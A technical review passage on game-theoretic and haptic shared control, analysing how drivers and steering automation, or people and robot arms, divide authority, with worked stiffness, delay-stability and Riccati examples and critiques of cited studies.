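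Wang and colleagues hold that a well-designed system should let all parties know each other very well. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* builds the individual driver's control preferences into the game. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* instead represents human behaviour as a random process that switches between modes, and designs the controller to keep disturbances from growing along a line of vehicles despite that uncertainty. This approach does not predict an equilibrium, but it also does not require the driver to work out the controller's plan. Na and Cole keep the game and suggest using torque feedback to inform the driver of that plan.

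## A driver and an automated controller turn the same steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver's hands and an electric motor turn the steering wheel together, so the wheel already provides the kind of torque feedback that Na and Cole suggested. Because the wheel can have only one angle at a time, conflict between them appears as opposing torques, which the driver can feel and an engineer can measure. In the collision-avoidance model, by contrast, the driver and the controller set separate steering angles that add up or cancel.

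### The torque balance on the wheel

Yeravdekar (2020), in *Modelling Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework*, gives the driver's arm and the motor the same structure. Each has a desired angle and pulls the wheel towards it through a spring and a damper. Write θ for the angle of the wheel, θ₁ for the angle the driver wants and θ₂ for the angle the controller wants. With stiffness K, damping C, wheel inertia J and friction b, the equations are

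J d²θ/dt² + b dθ/dt = T₁ + T₂ + road torque

T₁ = K₁(θ₁ − θ) + C₁(dθ₁/dt − dθ/dt)

T₂ = K₂(θ₂ − θ) + C₂(dθ₂/dt − dθ/dt)

The motor's stiffness is a software parameter, while the driver's depends on grip, posture and co-contraction, the simultaneous tensing of opposing muscles.

If both desired angles stay fixed and the road torque is negligible, the wheel comes to rest where the two spring torques cancel:

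θ = (K₁θ₁ + K₂θ₂) / (K₁ + K₂)

The wheel therefore settles at the average of the two desired angles, weighted by stiffness. This is the blending rule λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂ with λ = K₁/(K₁ + K₂), so greater stiffness gives more control authority. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) applies this idea to both parties. A driver gains authority by tensing the arms, and the automation can increase its own by raising its impedance, or resistance to being moved.

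The wheel is at rest, but the parties are still pushing. Each applies a torque of

K₁K₂(θ₁ − θ₂) / (K₁ + K₂)

in opposite directions. Suppose the driver wants 20 degrees to the right, the controller wants 20 degrees to the left, and each has a stiffness of 4 newton-metres per radian. The wheel stays in the middle and each side holds 1.4 newton-metres. If the driver doubles their stiffness, the wheel moves 6.7 degrees to the right and the torque rises to 1.9. If the controller then doubles its stiffness too, the wheel returns to the middle and the torque reaches 2.8. Mutual stiffening is thus a mechanical form of the escalation in the static example, with more effort and an unchanged position.

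If either the driver or the controller relaxes completely, the torque disappears and the other sets the wheel's position. If the motor were infinitely stiff, the driver could push against it but never move it. Yeravdekar therefore gives the motor a modest stiffness, roughly matched to that of the driver's arm.

Yeravdekar points out that with fixed stiffness, two parties who want to pass an obstacle on different sides can steer the car straight into it. In the earlier model, the cooperating parties chose that compromise, but here it results from the mechanics alone. Yeravdekar adds Nash and Stackelberg games in which each party chooses its desired angle, and stiffness determines how far that choice moves the wheel.

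### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

If the desired angles are fixed, two springs and dampers always settle, however stiff the springs are. But a driver and a controller keep revising their desired angles as the car moves, and each takes time to react. This delay can make the pair unstable even if each would be stable alone and both have the same target path.

Let x be the car's sideways distance from that path. As a deliberate simplification, suppose each party moves the car back at a speed proportional to the distance it observed τ seconds ago. Then

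dx/dt = −(k₁ + k₂) x(t − τ)

where k₁ and k₂ are the parties' correction gains, measured per second. (They are not the stiffnesses above.) Write k for their sum.

At the limit of stability, the car's side-to-side swings neither grow nor shrink. Substituting x = cos ωt, which describes such a swing, makes the left side of the equation −ω sin ωt and the right side −k cos(ωt − ωτ). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides agree when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, or about 1.57. The swings die out if kτ is smaller than this and grow if it is larger.

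If the driver and the controller each have a delay of 0.2 seconds and a gain of 5 per second, then kτ = 1.0 when either steers alone. The car overshoots, but each full swing is less than a quarter as large as the one before. When both steer, kτ = 2.0, and each full swing takes about three quarters of a second and is nearly twice as large as the last. The swings grow because both parties correct the whole error, so the car receives double the correction and has already gone too far by the time they see the result.

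The driver could restore stability by cutting their gain below about 2.85 per second. A controller with no delay and a gain of 5 would also stabilise this driver, whatever the driver's delay. But real controllers need time to compute. In the simulator that Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Who's the Boss?*, a planned steering path reached the wheel 0.3 seconds after the measurements it was based on, then stayed in use for another 0.3 seconds. Planning ahead offsets some of this delay if the controller predicts the car's motion correctly.

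The designer sets k₂ but must allow for a range of k₁ values. *Shared steering control between a driver and an automation* addresses this problem for a lane-keeping assistant. Its design method treats driver, vehicle and road as one system, models how the driver perceives and steers, and checks whether the system stays stable as the driver's parameters vary. The assistant avoided poor stability over a large range of driver models and improved lane-keeping in a fixed-base simulator. The simulator test had only one participant, so the evidence for robustness comes almost entirely from the analysis. *Systematic H2/H∞ haptic shared control synthesis for cars, parameterized by sharing level* extends this approach so that stability holds at any prescribed division of work between driver and assistant. It combines a criterion for typical disturbances (H2) with limits on the worst amplification (H∞).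 Such guarantees hold for drivers within the modelled range.

### Measuring conflict through torque

The simplest measure of conflict is how long the two torques have opposite signs. Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues used this measure to compare two designs in *A New Haptic Shared Controller Reducing Steering Conflicts* (2018). Sixteen drivers followed a simulated road with ten curves at 24 metres per second (about 86 kilometres an hour).

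The older design predicted the car's deviation from the centre of the road 0.7 seconds ahead and applied torque to correct it. The new one used a path and steering angles from a model of average driving. It corrected deviations from that path and also applied a feedforward torque, which helped turn the wheel into a curve before any error arose. Conflict fell by a factor of 2.3 and the driver's average torque by a factor of 3.2. The drivers did not rate the new controller as significantly more useful or satisfying.

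Two features of the experiment favour the new design. Scholtens and colleagues fitted its reference path to the average steering of the sixteen people who tested it, so it may suit other drivers less well. The new controller also supplied part of the torque needed to go round a curve, and drivers applied 2.8 times less torque than when they steered without help. The fall in driver torque therefore reflects this help as well as reduced conflict.

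Comparing the signs of the two torques can also miss a disagreement. On a real road, the tyres pull the wheel back towards the centre. If this pull acts as a third spring, as stiff as the driver's and the motor's, the wheel rests at a third of the sum of the two target angles. When the driver's target is 20 degrees and the controller's is 12, the wheel rests at 10.7 degrees. Both then push the same way, against the road, so the measure shows no conflict. Their torques oppose each other only if the controller's target is less than half the driver's. The measure also counts a tiny opposing torque as much as a large one.

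In an earlier paper, *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014) suspected that using the same controller settings for everyone caused many small conflicts, so they adjusted the controller's look-ahead parameters to match each driver. The steering angles desired by the driver and the controller then agreed better, but the torques did not fall meaningfully because differences in timing and road position remained.

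The spring model shows why timing matters. Suppose the controller's desired angle matches the driver's but lags it by 0.3 seconds. While the driver turns at 30 degrees per second, the two desired angles differ by 9 degrees, and the motor resists the driver's turn even though the controller is set to make the same turn 0.3 seconds later. Feedforward torque can reduce this lag, which may explain why Scholtens and colleagues succeeded where individual tuning had not.

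*Effects and acceptance of haptic shared control design choices for car steering* supports that explanation. In a simulator study, total torque conflict was 70 per cent lower at the strongest feedforward setting than at the weakest, and acceptance was higher. More help can therefore reduce conflict if it arrives at the right time. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* also finds that controllers which include a driver model reduce conflict at the wheel, though researchers have tested few of them in real vehicles.

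### Whether sharing the wheel prevents collisions

Low steering torque is of little use if the car collides with something. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared haptic shared control with two schemes that switch full control between the driver and the automation. Under "autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button. Under "active safety", the driver steered until the automation detected a likely collision and took over.

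Eleven people drove a simulated military vehicle at 10 metres per second past ten obstacles in each run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect two others, so at least one of them could detect each obstacle. The table gives the number of obstacles hit.

| Scheme | Both could detect it | Driver could not see it | Automation could not detect it | All obstacles |
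|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

Either party alone would have hit 20 per cent of the obstacles. All three schemes did much better, and haptic shared control had the fewest hits. But the schemes differed significantly only on obstacles the driver could not see, where active safety did worse than the other two. The experiment therefore does not establish that haptic shared control is safer than autopilot.

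Sharing the wheel introduced a few collisions that neither the driver nor the automation would have had alone. In the column for obstacles that both could detect, drivers alone hit none of 264 and the automation alone hit none of 24, but the three teams hit 9 of 594.

Unlike the simple spring, this haptic controller included the driver's current steering angle when it planned its path, which tended to bring its target closer to the driver's. Its motor also responded to accumulated error. With the gains that Bhardwaj and colleagues list, a driver who held the wheel at a fixed angle from the controller's target would meet twice the initial torque after half a second, and more after that. The replanning matters because this growing resistance would exhaust a driver in a long disagreement. The motor could produce up to 66 newton-metres, and drivers could overpower it easily only because of the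 gains chosen.

### Changing stiffness during the disagreement

A controller with fixed stiffness resists the driver equally whether the driver is avoiding a child or drifting off the road. In *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, Izadi and Ghasemi (2020) describe a controller that varies the motor's stiffness and damping to minimise a cost function with three terms: the wheel's distance from the driver's desired angle, its distance from the controller's desired angle, and the torque a sensor measures between the driver and the controller.

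The effect of each term is easiest to see when the wheel is at rest. Let D be the difference between the desired angles and s the controller's share of the total stiffness. The wheel is then sD from the driver's target and (1 − s)D from the controller's, and the opposing torque is K₁sD. If each term is squared and the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the cost is

D²[w₁s² + w₂(1 − s)² + w₃K₁²s²]

which is lowest when

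s = w₂ / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃K₁²)

The corresponding motor stiffness is K₂ = w₂K₁/(w₁ + w₃K₁²).

Without the penalty on torque, w₃ is zero and the motor stiffens in exact proportion to the driver, so a driver who pushes harder feels more resistance and gains no more control. The penalty makes the controller's share fall as the driver stiffens, which allows a determined driver to override the controller. Once K₁ exceeds √(w₁/w₃), the motor's stiffness falls as well.

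Izadi and Ghasemi simulated obstacle avoidance with cooperative and uncooperative drivers. When authority was meant to pass to the driver, the controller used lower stiffness and the disagreement shrank. When authority was meant to pass to the automation because the driver's steering was insufficient, the controller used higher stiffness and avoided the obstacle. The direction of the transfer was part of each scenario, so these results show that changing stiffness can transfer authority, but not that the controller can decide well who should have it.

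The method also needs information that is not readily available in a car. Izadi and Ghasemi treat the driver's stiffness as measured and the driver's desired angle as known, but Yeravdekar notes that nobody can measure this angle directly. Estimating stiffness normally requires small test movements of the wheel, which could annoy the driver or disturb the steering, although grip force may offer a substitute. A steady torque reading alone is not enough to determine both quantities, because a reading of 1.4 newton-metres could come from a driver with a stiffness of 4 newton-metres per radian who wants another 20 degrees, or from one with a stiffness of 8 who wants another 10.

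Some adaptive controllers respond to the car's position instead of estimating the driver's intention. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, describe a 2009 design by Abbink and Mulder that raised its authority as the car moved away from the centre of the lane. It made steering more laborious because it increased the torque in a conflict and did not let drivers settle for a good-enough position. Zwaan and colleagues say that drivers tend to prefer controllers with low authority. They based their own adaptive rule on the time left before the car would cross the lane marking. Such a rule is better suited to tolerating a driver who is off-centre but in no danger of leaving the lane.

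### Changing the game during a takeover

When automation returns control to a driver, its authority has to fall to zero. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* does this through the cost functions, multiplying the driver's weights on tracking error by α and the automation's by 1 − α, then recalculating the feedback Nash equilibrium. Each party's torque is a set of gains times the deviation from the desired state. The gain on steering angle acts as a stiffness, so changing the weights changes the stiffness indirectly.

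An abrupt takeover switches α from 0 to 1. Other rules raise it steadily or hold it at 0.5. The proposed adaptive rule is

α = 1 − min(0.5 + c₁e₁ + c₂e₂, 1)

where e₁ is the distance from the reference path, e₂ is the error in heading, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the driver follows the path perfectly, the two parties share authority equally. As the errors grow, the automation takes more.

Ten people drove a simulator to provide data for the driver models, which were then used to simulate the takeovers. In a double lane change at 120 kilometres an hour, equal sharing reduced a combined measure of error by 10.6 per cent compared with an abrupt switch, and the adaptive rule reduced it further. In a single lane change, one modelled driver's steering input ranged from −2.0 to 1.9 after the abrupt switch and from −0.9 to 0.9 under the adaptive rule.

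The formula gives the driver at most half the authority during the transition. At the end α becomes 1, so even a driver who has followed the path perfectly jumps from half to full authority in a single step. This jump is smaller than the one in the abrupt takeover.

A more serious limitation is that the driver and the automation have the same reference path. The simulations test how to help a driver who tracks that path imperfectly, not how to resolve a disagreement about where to go. If the driver left the path to avoid something the automation had not detected, the errors would grow and the rule would strengthen the automation, as in the 2009 lane-keeping design. The vehicle model also has no reaction delay, so these simulations could not show the instability in the delay example.

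*Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* concerns the accelerator and brake, because a driver has to match speeds and find a gap before merging. It models the driver as switching randomly between two modes, one for low task difficulty and one for high. The controller estimates the current mode, and the designers choose its gains to tolerate errors in that estimate.

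A minimal-intervention version adds a penalty on the automation's own effort. In simulations based on recorded traffic, it acted less and gave a more comfortable ride than the version without the penalty, but was somewhat less stable and less efficient. In both versions, the automation adds its input to the driver's without reducing the driver's. The approach suits a driver who shares the controller's goal but whose behaviour varies. It helps less when the driver and controller swerve in opposite directions, because neither a better estimate of task difficulty nor a smoother speed determines which side the controller should choose.

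### Softening the controller's strategy

*SoftNash* (Inui and Ryu, 2025) also penalises excessive intervention, but within a linear-quadratic game. It studies a virtual fixture, a force that guides a person's hand along a path while they operate a robot remotely. A conventional fixture pulls the hand back whenever it leaves the path, even if the person meant to leave it.

SoftNash adds a term, weighted by the softness parameter σ, to the fixture's cost function. The term grows with the difference between the fixture's action and a scaled copy of the person's command. At σ = 0, the fixture plays its ordinary Nash strategy. As σ rises, the fixture's corrective gains shrink and its action becomes more like the person's command.

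The static example with two targets shows how this can help both sides. Adding σ(u₂ − u₁)² to the controller's cost, with σ = 2, changes the controller's best response from −0.9(1 + u₁) to −(9 + 7u₁)/12. The operator's best response stays the same, and the equilibrium inputs fall from 9 and −9 to about 3.3 and −2.7. The position moves to 0.63, towards the operator's target. Measured by the original cost functions, the operator's cost falls from 90 to 12 and the controller's from 90 to 31. The controller's cost falls even though the position is further from its target, because its softer response gives the operator less reason to push.

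Inui and Ryu tested the method on twelve volunteers, who used a haptic stylus to follow a moving point in three dimensions for 60 seconds in each mode. They measured conflict as the total work that the assisting force did against the movement of the hand.

| Assistance | Average tracking error | Conflict energy (joules) | Workload (0–100) | Sense of agency (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | about 9 mm | 0.053 | 44.0 | 2.05 |
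| Nash, σ = 0 | about 9 mm | 0.040 | 43.9 | 2.68 |
| SoftNash, σ = 1 | about 9 mm | 0.020 | 32.5 | 3.68 |
| SoftNash, σ = 2 | about 9 mm | 0.012 | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| SoftNash, σ = 3 | about 9 mm | 0.017 | 35.4 | 5.28 |
| SoftNash, σ = 8 | about 14 mm | at most 0.014 | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| None | about 15 mm | 0 | 65.0 | 6.37 |

At σ = 2, the fixture kept nearly all of its accuracy benefit and produced 77 per cent less conflict energy than the conventional version. People also found the task much easier and felt more in control. With very high softness, the fixture hardly resisted or helped them.

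Conflict energy misses conflict when two parties push equally hard against each other and the device does not move, because no work is done and the measure is zero. The sign-based measure that Scholtens and colleagues used would count this as continuous conflict. A controller that does nothing also gets a perfect score of zero conflict energy. Inui and Ryu therefore divided conflict energy by the total assistance delivered, and this ratio still fell by about half for σ between 1 and 3.

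The experiment supports softness as a way to make guidance less intrusive, but it tests only part of the game. The fixture took the person's command as given, and Inui and Ryu did not check whether people changed their strategy in response. The volunteers and the fixture also had the same target. The case is harder when the driver wants to go right and the controller steers left. Softness then favours the driver, which is a good default if the driver has seen something the controller has not detected, but a bad one if the driver is asleep.

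### When the driver cannot feel the disagreement

A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so the automation can alter the driver's command without applying any torque to the driver's hands. Li, Li and colleagues (2017) consider this an advantage in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, because physical conflict can be uncomfortable. However, the driver has to infer the controller's action from how the car moves.

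The road wheels receive the combined command λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂, where u₁ is the driver's command, u₂ is the controller's, and 1 − λ is the automation's weight. The controller computes u₂ from its own path and ignores the driver's steering. The modelled driver has learned how the controller behaves and allows for it. When Li and colleagues simulated an obstacle that the automation had missed, this driver needed more effort as the automation's weight rose, and the car followed the avoidance path less closely. A driver model without such learning avoided the obstacle even less successfully because it did not compensate for the controller's steering towards the original path.

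To return authority in such cases, Li and colleagues compare the driver's actual steering with the steering they would expect if the driver and controller had the same target path. When the average difference over a one-second window passes a threshold, λ switches from 0.3 to 0.7. In the simulation, the switch came one second after the driver's intention changed, by which time a car moving at 20 metres per second has travelled 20 metres.

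The switch can also make the steering command jump. Suppose the driver needs a steering command of 10 degrees to the right while the automation's input is 10 degrees to the left. With λ at 0.3, the driver has to turn the wheel 57 degrees to the right. If λ then changes to 0.7 while the wheel stays there, the command jumps from 10 degrees to 37. To keep it at 10, the driver would have to bring the wheel back to 19 degrees immediately.

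The modelled driver's input drops suddenly at the switch, which Li and colleagues regard as a drawback that needs further work. The modelled driver is given the new weight as soon as it applies, but a real driver would have to discover it from an unexpectedly sharp turn in the middle of an emergency. Changing λ gradually would make the drop less abrupt, but it would also delay the transfer of authority.

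Yeravdekar objects more generally to letting the automation set the weight, because the driver cannot overrule it if it fails or chooses the wrong value. With a shared mechanical wheel, the driver can gain authority by tensing their arms, without any change in the controller, provided the motor is weak enough. In the steer-by-wire model, the driver's steering has no effect once λ reaches zero. In Li and colleagues' calculation, the driver then relaxes and stops steering, because effort is still penalized.

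## A person and a robot move the same object

The driver in the steer-by-wire model relaxes because the model penalizes effort. Such a penalty can also create conflict between two parties who share a goal. When a person and a robot arm carry a table to an agreed place, each party's penalty is smaller if the other does more of the work. Game-theoretic controllers for such robots use the person's likely force to calculate how hard the robot should pull.

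### Two parties with one target

Let x be the object's distance from the target, and let the person and the robot each add to its speed:

dx/dt = u₁ + u₂

Each party's cost is the integral of 3x² + u² over time, where u is that party's input. In a feedback strategy, the party pulls in proportion to the distance x, so u = −px, where p is its gain.

Suppose that, for a person working alone, the lowest possible remaining cost from position x is px². With the best input u, cost builds up at the same rate as the remaining cost falls, so the minimum of 3x² + u² + 2pxu over u is zero. The minimum is at u = −px. Substituting this gives 3 − p² = 0, a Riccati equation in its simplest form, so the gain p is 1.73.

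If the robot also pulls, with gain p₂, the object moves towards the target even when the person does nothing. The person's equation then has an extra term for that help, and so does the robot's:

3 − p₁² − 2p₁p₂ = 0

3 − p₂² − 2p₁p₂ = 0

These Riccati equations are coupled because each contains the other party's gain. Solving the first gives the person's best response, p₁ = √(p₂² + 3) − p₂. Each gain is the best response to the other only when both are 1, which is the feedback Nash equilibrium. The table gives each party's cost as a multiple of the squared starting distance.

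| Assumption | Person's gain | Robot's gain | Total gain | Person's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person works alone | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Each acts as if alone | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Only the robot allows for the other | 1.73 | 0.72 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| Feedback Nash equilibrium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the equilibrium, the person and the robot each apply less effort because each relies on the other. The object takes 0.35 seconds to cover half the remaining distance, compared with 0.20 seconds when each acts as if alone. Each party's accumulated effort is 42 per cent lower, but the accumulated squared distance is 73 per cent higher, and both parties' costs rise.

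Two parties who ignore each other therefore do better in this example. Their gains of 1.73 are also the cooperative solution when their costs are weighted equally. But neither has a reason to keep its gain that high. If the robot reduces its gain to 0.72, for instance, it lowers its own cost and raises the person's.

A party pushes less when it anticipates help and more when it anticipates resistance, so the opposed targets of the basic model reverse the effect. The person's target is now at +1 and the robot's is at −1, with the same equation of motion and weights. If each acts as if alone, the object rests midway between the targets and each party pushes with a force of 1.73. At the feedback equilibrium the object still rests midway, but each party pushes with a force of 3, and its cost per second doubles from 6 to 12.

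### How the robot learns the person's gain

The robot needs the person's gain to calculate a best response, but no sensor measures it directly. In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019) combined a game-theoretic controller with an observer, an algorithm that infers a hidden quantity from measured ones. In the task, as Drnach and Ting describe it in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, a person holds a handle at the end of a robot arm and moves it to a set place in a plane.

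A real object has mass M and damping D, and the inputs are forces:

M d²x/dt² + D dx/dt = u₁ + u₂

The state z now holds the distance from the goal and the velocity, and the equation of motion takes the form dz/dt = Az + B(u₁ + u₂). Each party's cost accumulates zᵀQᵢz plus the square of its own force, where Qᵢ holds the weights on error. The strategies are uᵢ = −BᵀPᵢz, and the matrices P₁ and P₂ solve

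(A − BBᵀPⱼ)ᵀPᵢ + Pᵢ(A − BBᵀPⱼ) + Qᵢ − PᵢBBᵀPᵢ = 0

once with the person as party i and once with the robot. The expression A − BBᵀPⱼ describes how the object moves if party i does nothing while party j keeps pulling. In the scalar example it is simply −pⱼ, and the equation reduces to the pair above.

The observer runs a model of the object alongside the real one. Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out its equations and extend them from a fixed goal to a moving one. For the scalar example, let h be the person's true gain and ĥ the estimate. A simplified version of the observer is

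dx̂/dt = −ĥx + u₂ − Γ(x̂ − x)

dĥ/dt = α(x̂ − x)x

where x̂ is the predicted position, Γ draws the prediction back towards the measured position, and α sets the speed of learning. If the person pulls harder than ĥ implies, the object gets closer to the target than the model predicts. The difference x̂ − x is then positive on the positive side of the target, and the estimate rises.

The stability argument for the observer uses a single number that combines the two kinds of error:

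V = (x̂ − x)²/2 + (ĥ − h)²/(2α)

If the gain h is constant, the rate of change of V is −Γ(x̂ − x)². V therefore never grows, the prediction error goes to zero and the estimate stays bounded. The argument also assumes that the robot can measure the full state and knows the target.

Even then, ĥ may not converge to h. Once the object reaches the target, x is zero and every possible gain predicts zero force. The estimate is guaranteed to converge only if the motion is "persistently exciting", meaning it keeps varying enough to distinguish one gain from another. Musić and Hirche therefore used target paths made of several sine waves.

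A robot with a force sensor at the person's grip can learn the gain more directly, by fitting a line to force against state. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Human-Robot-Human Physical Interaction Based on N-Player Game Theory*, do this for one robot and two people, with a forgetting factor that discounts old data. Their stability theorem assumes that the people also estimate their partners' gains and solve the same equations. Under the theorem the state converges to zero, but the gains can be learned correctly only if the motion continues. In their simulation it does, because the three parties keep moving the object back and forth over 20 centimetres.

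### Assistance that turns into resistance

Li and colleagues report that their observer and controller together produced stable interaction, in simulations and with human subjects, and let the partners complete the task with minimum effort. Judging such a controller by effort favours it because, as the scalar example shows, the equilibrium reduces accuracy as well as effort.

Drnach and Ting's simulations included a person whose strategy changed slowly, as during recovery of strength, and one whose strategy varied greatly, as may happen after an injury. The robot adapted to both. In the experiments, it gave healthy people more help when they were too weak to finish the reach, and it switched automatically from assisting them to competing with them as they improved. The competition is deliberate, because patients can make less effort if the robot always makes up the shortfall.

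One controller can do both under a rule that Zou and colleagues use. They fix the sum of all the parties' weights on error and give the robot whatever remains after subtracting the people's weights. Suppose the total in the scalar example is 6. If the person's weight is 1, the person pulls with a gain of 0.23 and the robot with 2.01. If it is 3, they share the work equally. If it is 7, the robot's weight becomes −1 and its gain −0.18, so the robot pushes the object gently away from the target while the person pulls with a gain of 2.83. Their stability proof requires the robot's weight to be positive, so it does not cover this last case.

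Musić and Hirche object to the cost function that Li and colleagues assumed for the person, because earlier studies of reaching suggest that people minimise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. If so, the robot can still learn a gain that describes the person's pull, but it calculates the equilibrium using a cost function that the person is not minimising.

### When the gain changes faster than the observer learns

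If the person's gain varies, the rate of change of V has an additional term, −(ĥ − h)(dh/dt)/α. This term can be positive, so V can grow and the proof no longer holds. A larger α makes the term smaller, but it also makes the estimate follow sensor noise. Musić and Hirche used an α of 10,000 in simulation and only 10 when a person and a robot shared the task.

Suppose a person alternates between resting (a gain of 0) and pulling (a gain of 2) too quickly for the observer to follow. The observer's estimate of the person's gain then stays near 1, and so does the robot's gain. The robot's best gain would be 1.73 during the rests and 0.65 during the pulls, so it helps too little while the person rests and too much while the person pulls.

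A sudden grip can be more serious. While the person rests, the robot's gain is 1.73. If the person then takes hold and pulls with the same gain, the total is 3.46 until the observer catches up, and then falls to 2.45. In the delay model of the shared steering wheel, when both parties react half a second late, the system is stable only up to a total gain of 3.14. The swings would therefore grow while the robot was learning and die out afterwards.

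These failures follow from the model's assumptions, and Li and colleagues' simulations of a highly variable person suggest that a well-tuned controller tolerates some variation. But a robot can take much longer to learn about a person than someone gripping a load expects. In the experiments in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026), estimates of how much a person cared about error took about 15 seconds to level off once the person became active, though they fell quickly when the person went limp.

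### Whether people respond to the robot's strategy

Musić and Hirche give the robot a cost function that also counts the person's effort. In the scalar example, adding u₁² to the robot's cost lowers the person's gain from 1 to 0.89 and raises the robot's to 1.25. The robot treats the person's rule as fixed, so it can reduce the person's effort only by bringing the object to the target sooner.

Musić and Hirche tested the design with a haptic device through which a person moved a virtual tool along a line, following a target for 60 seconds. Tracking was better with the robot's help than without it, and the robot's feedback gains became constant. They take the constant gains as a sign that the person and the robot reached an equilibrium. But constant gains show only that the robot's estimate settled, which would also happen if the person ignored the robot and acted from a fixed habit.

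Hafs and colleagues ran a better test by varying the robot's strategy. Their participants wore a robotic exoskeleton on the right wrist, carrying a one-kilogram load, and followed an irregularly moving target on a screen. The controller plans 1.5 seconds ahead. It estimates the person's cost weights by searching for those whose Nash equilibrium best reproduces the person's torque over the last quarter of a second.

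The finite horizon avoids two problems. Holding up a load takes steady effort, so the total cost over an infinite horizon is infinite. Also, earlier controllers like the one Li and colleagues built cannot identify the person's cost function when the person performs the task well, because there is no error to learn from.

In the test of the estimator, ten people alternated between active and passive phases. Another twenty then tracked the target with and without assistance. With assistance, they applied less torque, showed less muscle activity and tracked more accurately. Differences between people accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the estimated weight on position error, so the estimates reflected fairly stable individual habits. The correlation between the person's torque and the robot's rose over successive trials, as each adjusted to the other.

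The same twenty people then worked with four settings of an assistance parameter λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the robot's penalty on its own effort from 1.5 to 0.5 and raises its penalty on the person's effort from 0.5 to 1.5. As λ rose, people applied less torque and the robot more, while position error stayed about the same. People who contributed more than average at one setting also tended to do so at the others, except at λ = 1, where the robot supplied most of the effort.

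People thus adapt to the robot's strategy, and a designer can use λ to make them work more or less. Hafs and colleagues go further and call the results compelling evidence that people interact in a game-theoretic manner. That claim fits poorly with the finding that people's estimated weight on error fell as λ rose. In a Nash game with fixed preferences, a more helpful robot reduces the person's effort but doesn't change their weight on error. People may have cared less about error once the robot did more, or some other change, such as slacking, may appear in the model as a change of preference. Musić and Hirche cite an experiment by Inga and colleagues that also found different human cost functions in shared and manual control.

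The model's torque estimates also differed from the measured torque by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, and were mostly too low. The controller limited the device's motor to 2 newton-metres. Hafs and colleagues attribute the error to noise in human sensing and movement, which their model of the person leaves out.

### Choosing between cooperation and competition

All these controllers assume that the person and the robot share a target, so an observer can estimate the person's gain wrongly when their targets differ. Suppose the robot's target is 0, the object is at 1, and the person pulls it towards 2 with a force of 1. If the observer models this force as error correction around 0, it estimates the person's gain as −1. The robot's best response is a gain of 3, so it pulls three times as hard as it would with a cooperative partner.

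*Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, by Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, gives the person and the robot separate targets and changes the type of game during the task. The robot behaves like a virtual mass and damper driven by both the person's measured force and the robot's calculated force. The controller infers the person's target by moving its estimate in the direction the person pushes.

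The parameter α, unrelated to the observer's learning rate, is the weight on the person's cost. Above 0.5, the controller uses the cooperative solution, in which the person and the robot both work towards a weighted average of their targets. Below 0.5, it uses non-cooperative strategies, in which the robot pulls towards its own planned path. Fuzzy rules, which blend graded conditions such as "close" and "far", determine α. They favour the robot near an obstacle, near the edge of its reach, near its final target, and near postures in which the arm cannot move freely in every direction.

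Unlike the cooperative solution, the non-cooperative strategies produce opposing forces, which Franceschi and colleagues regard as a way for the person to learn that the robot is trying to lead. These forces are weaker than at an exact equilibrium because each party's strategy only multiplies the object's distance from that party's target by a gain, without adding a constant push to counter the other party's pull. With targets of +1 and −1 and the scalar example's gains of 1, each party would push with a force of 1 at the midpoint, compared with 3 at the exact equilibrium.

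Five people tested the controller on an industrial robot arm. Franceschi and colleagues compared it with manual guidance, in which the robot only follows, and with impedance control, in which a virtual spring pulls the arm towards a planned path.

| Situation | Role arbitration | Impedance control | Manual guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robot knows of an obstacle | Avoided it almost always | Avoided it almost always | Hit the virtual obstacle |
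| Only the person knows of an obstacle | Avoided it and kept best within the arm's reach | Avoided it but sometimes exceeded the safe reach | Avoided it, but two people overextended the arm and triggered emergency stops |
| The person must make an extra stop | Reached it precisely | Did not reach it | Reached it precisely |

Only role arbitration coped with all three situations. But Franceschi and colleagues had asked participants to let the robot lead if they sensed it taking control, which removed much of the conflict the method is meant to manage. The rules also depend on the arm's position rather than on who has the better information. If an obstacle known only to the person stood close to the robot's final target, α would be low there, and the robot would pull towards its original path even though the person was right to leave it.

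### Equilibria when forces have limits

The coupled Riccati equations assume unlimited forces and positions. Hafs and colleagues calculate a torque on that assumption, then cap it at 2 newton-metres. In the scalar example, a robot with a gain of 1 and a limit of 2 supplies only 2 when the object is 5 units away. The person's gain of 1 was a best response to a robot that would supply 5, so the pair is no longer in equilibrium.

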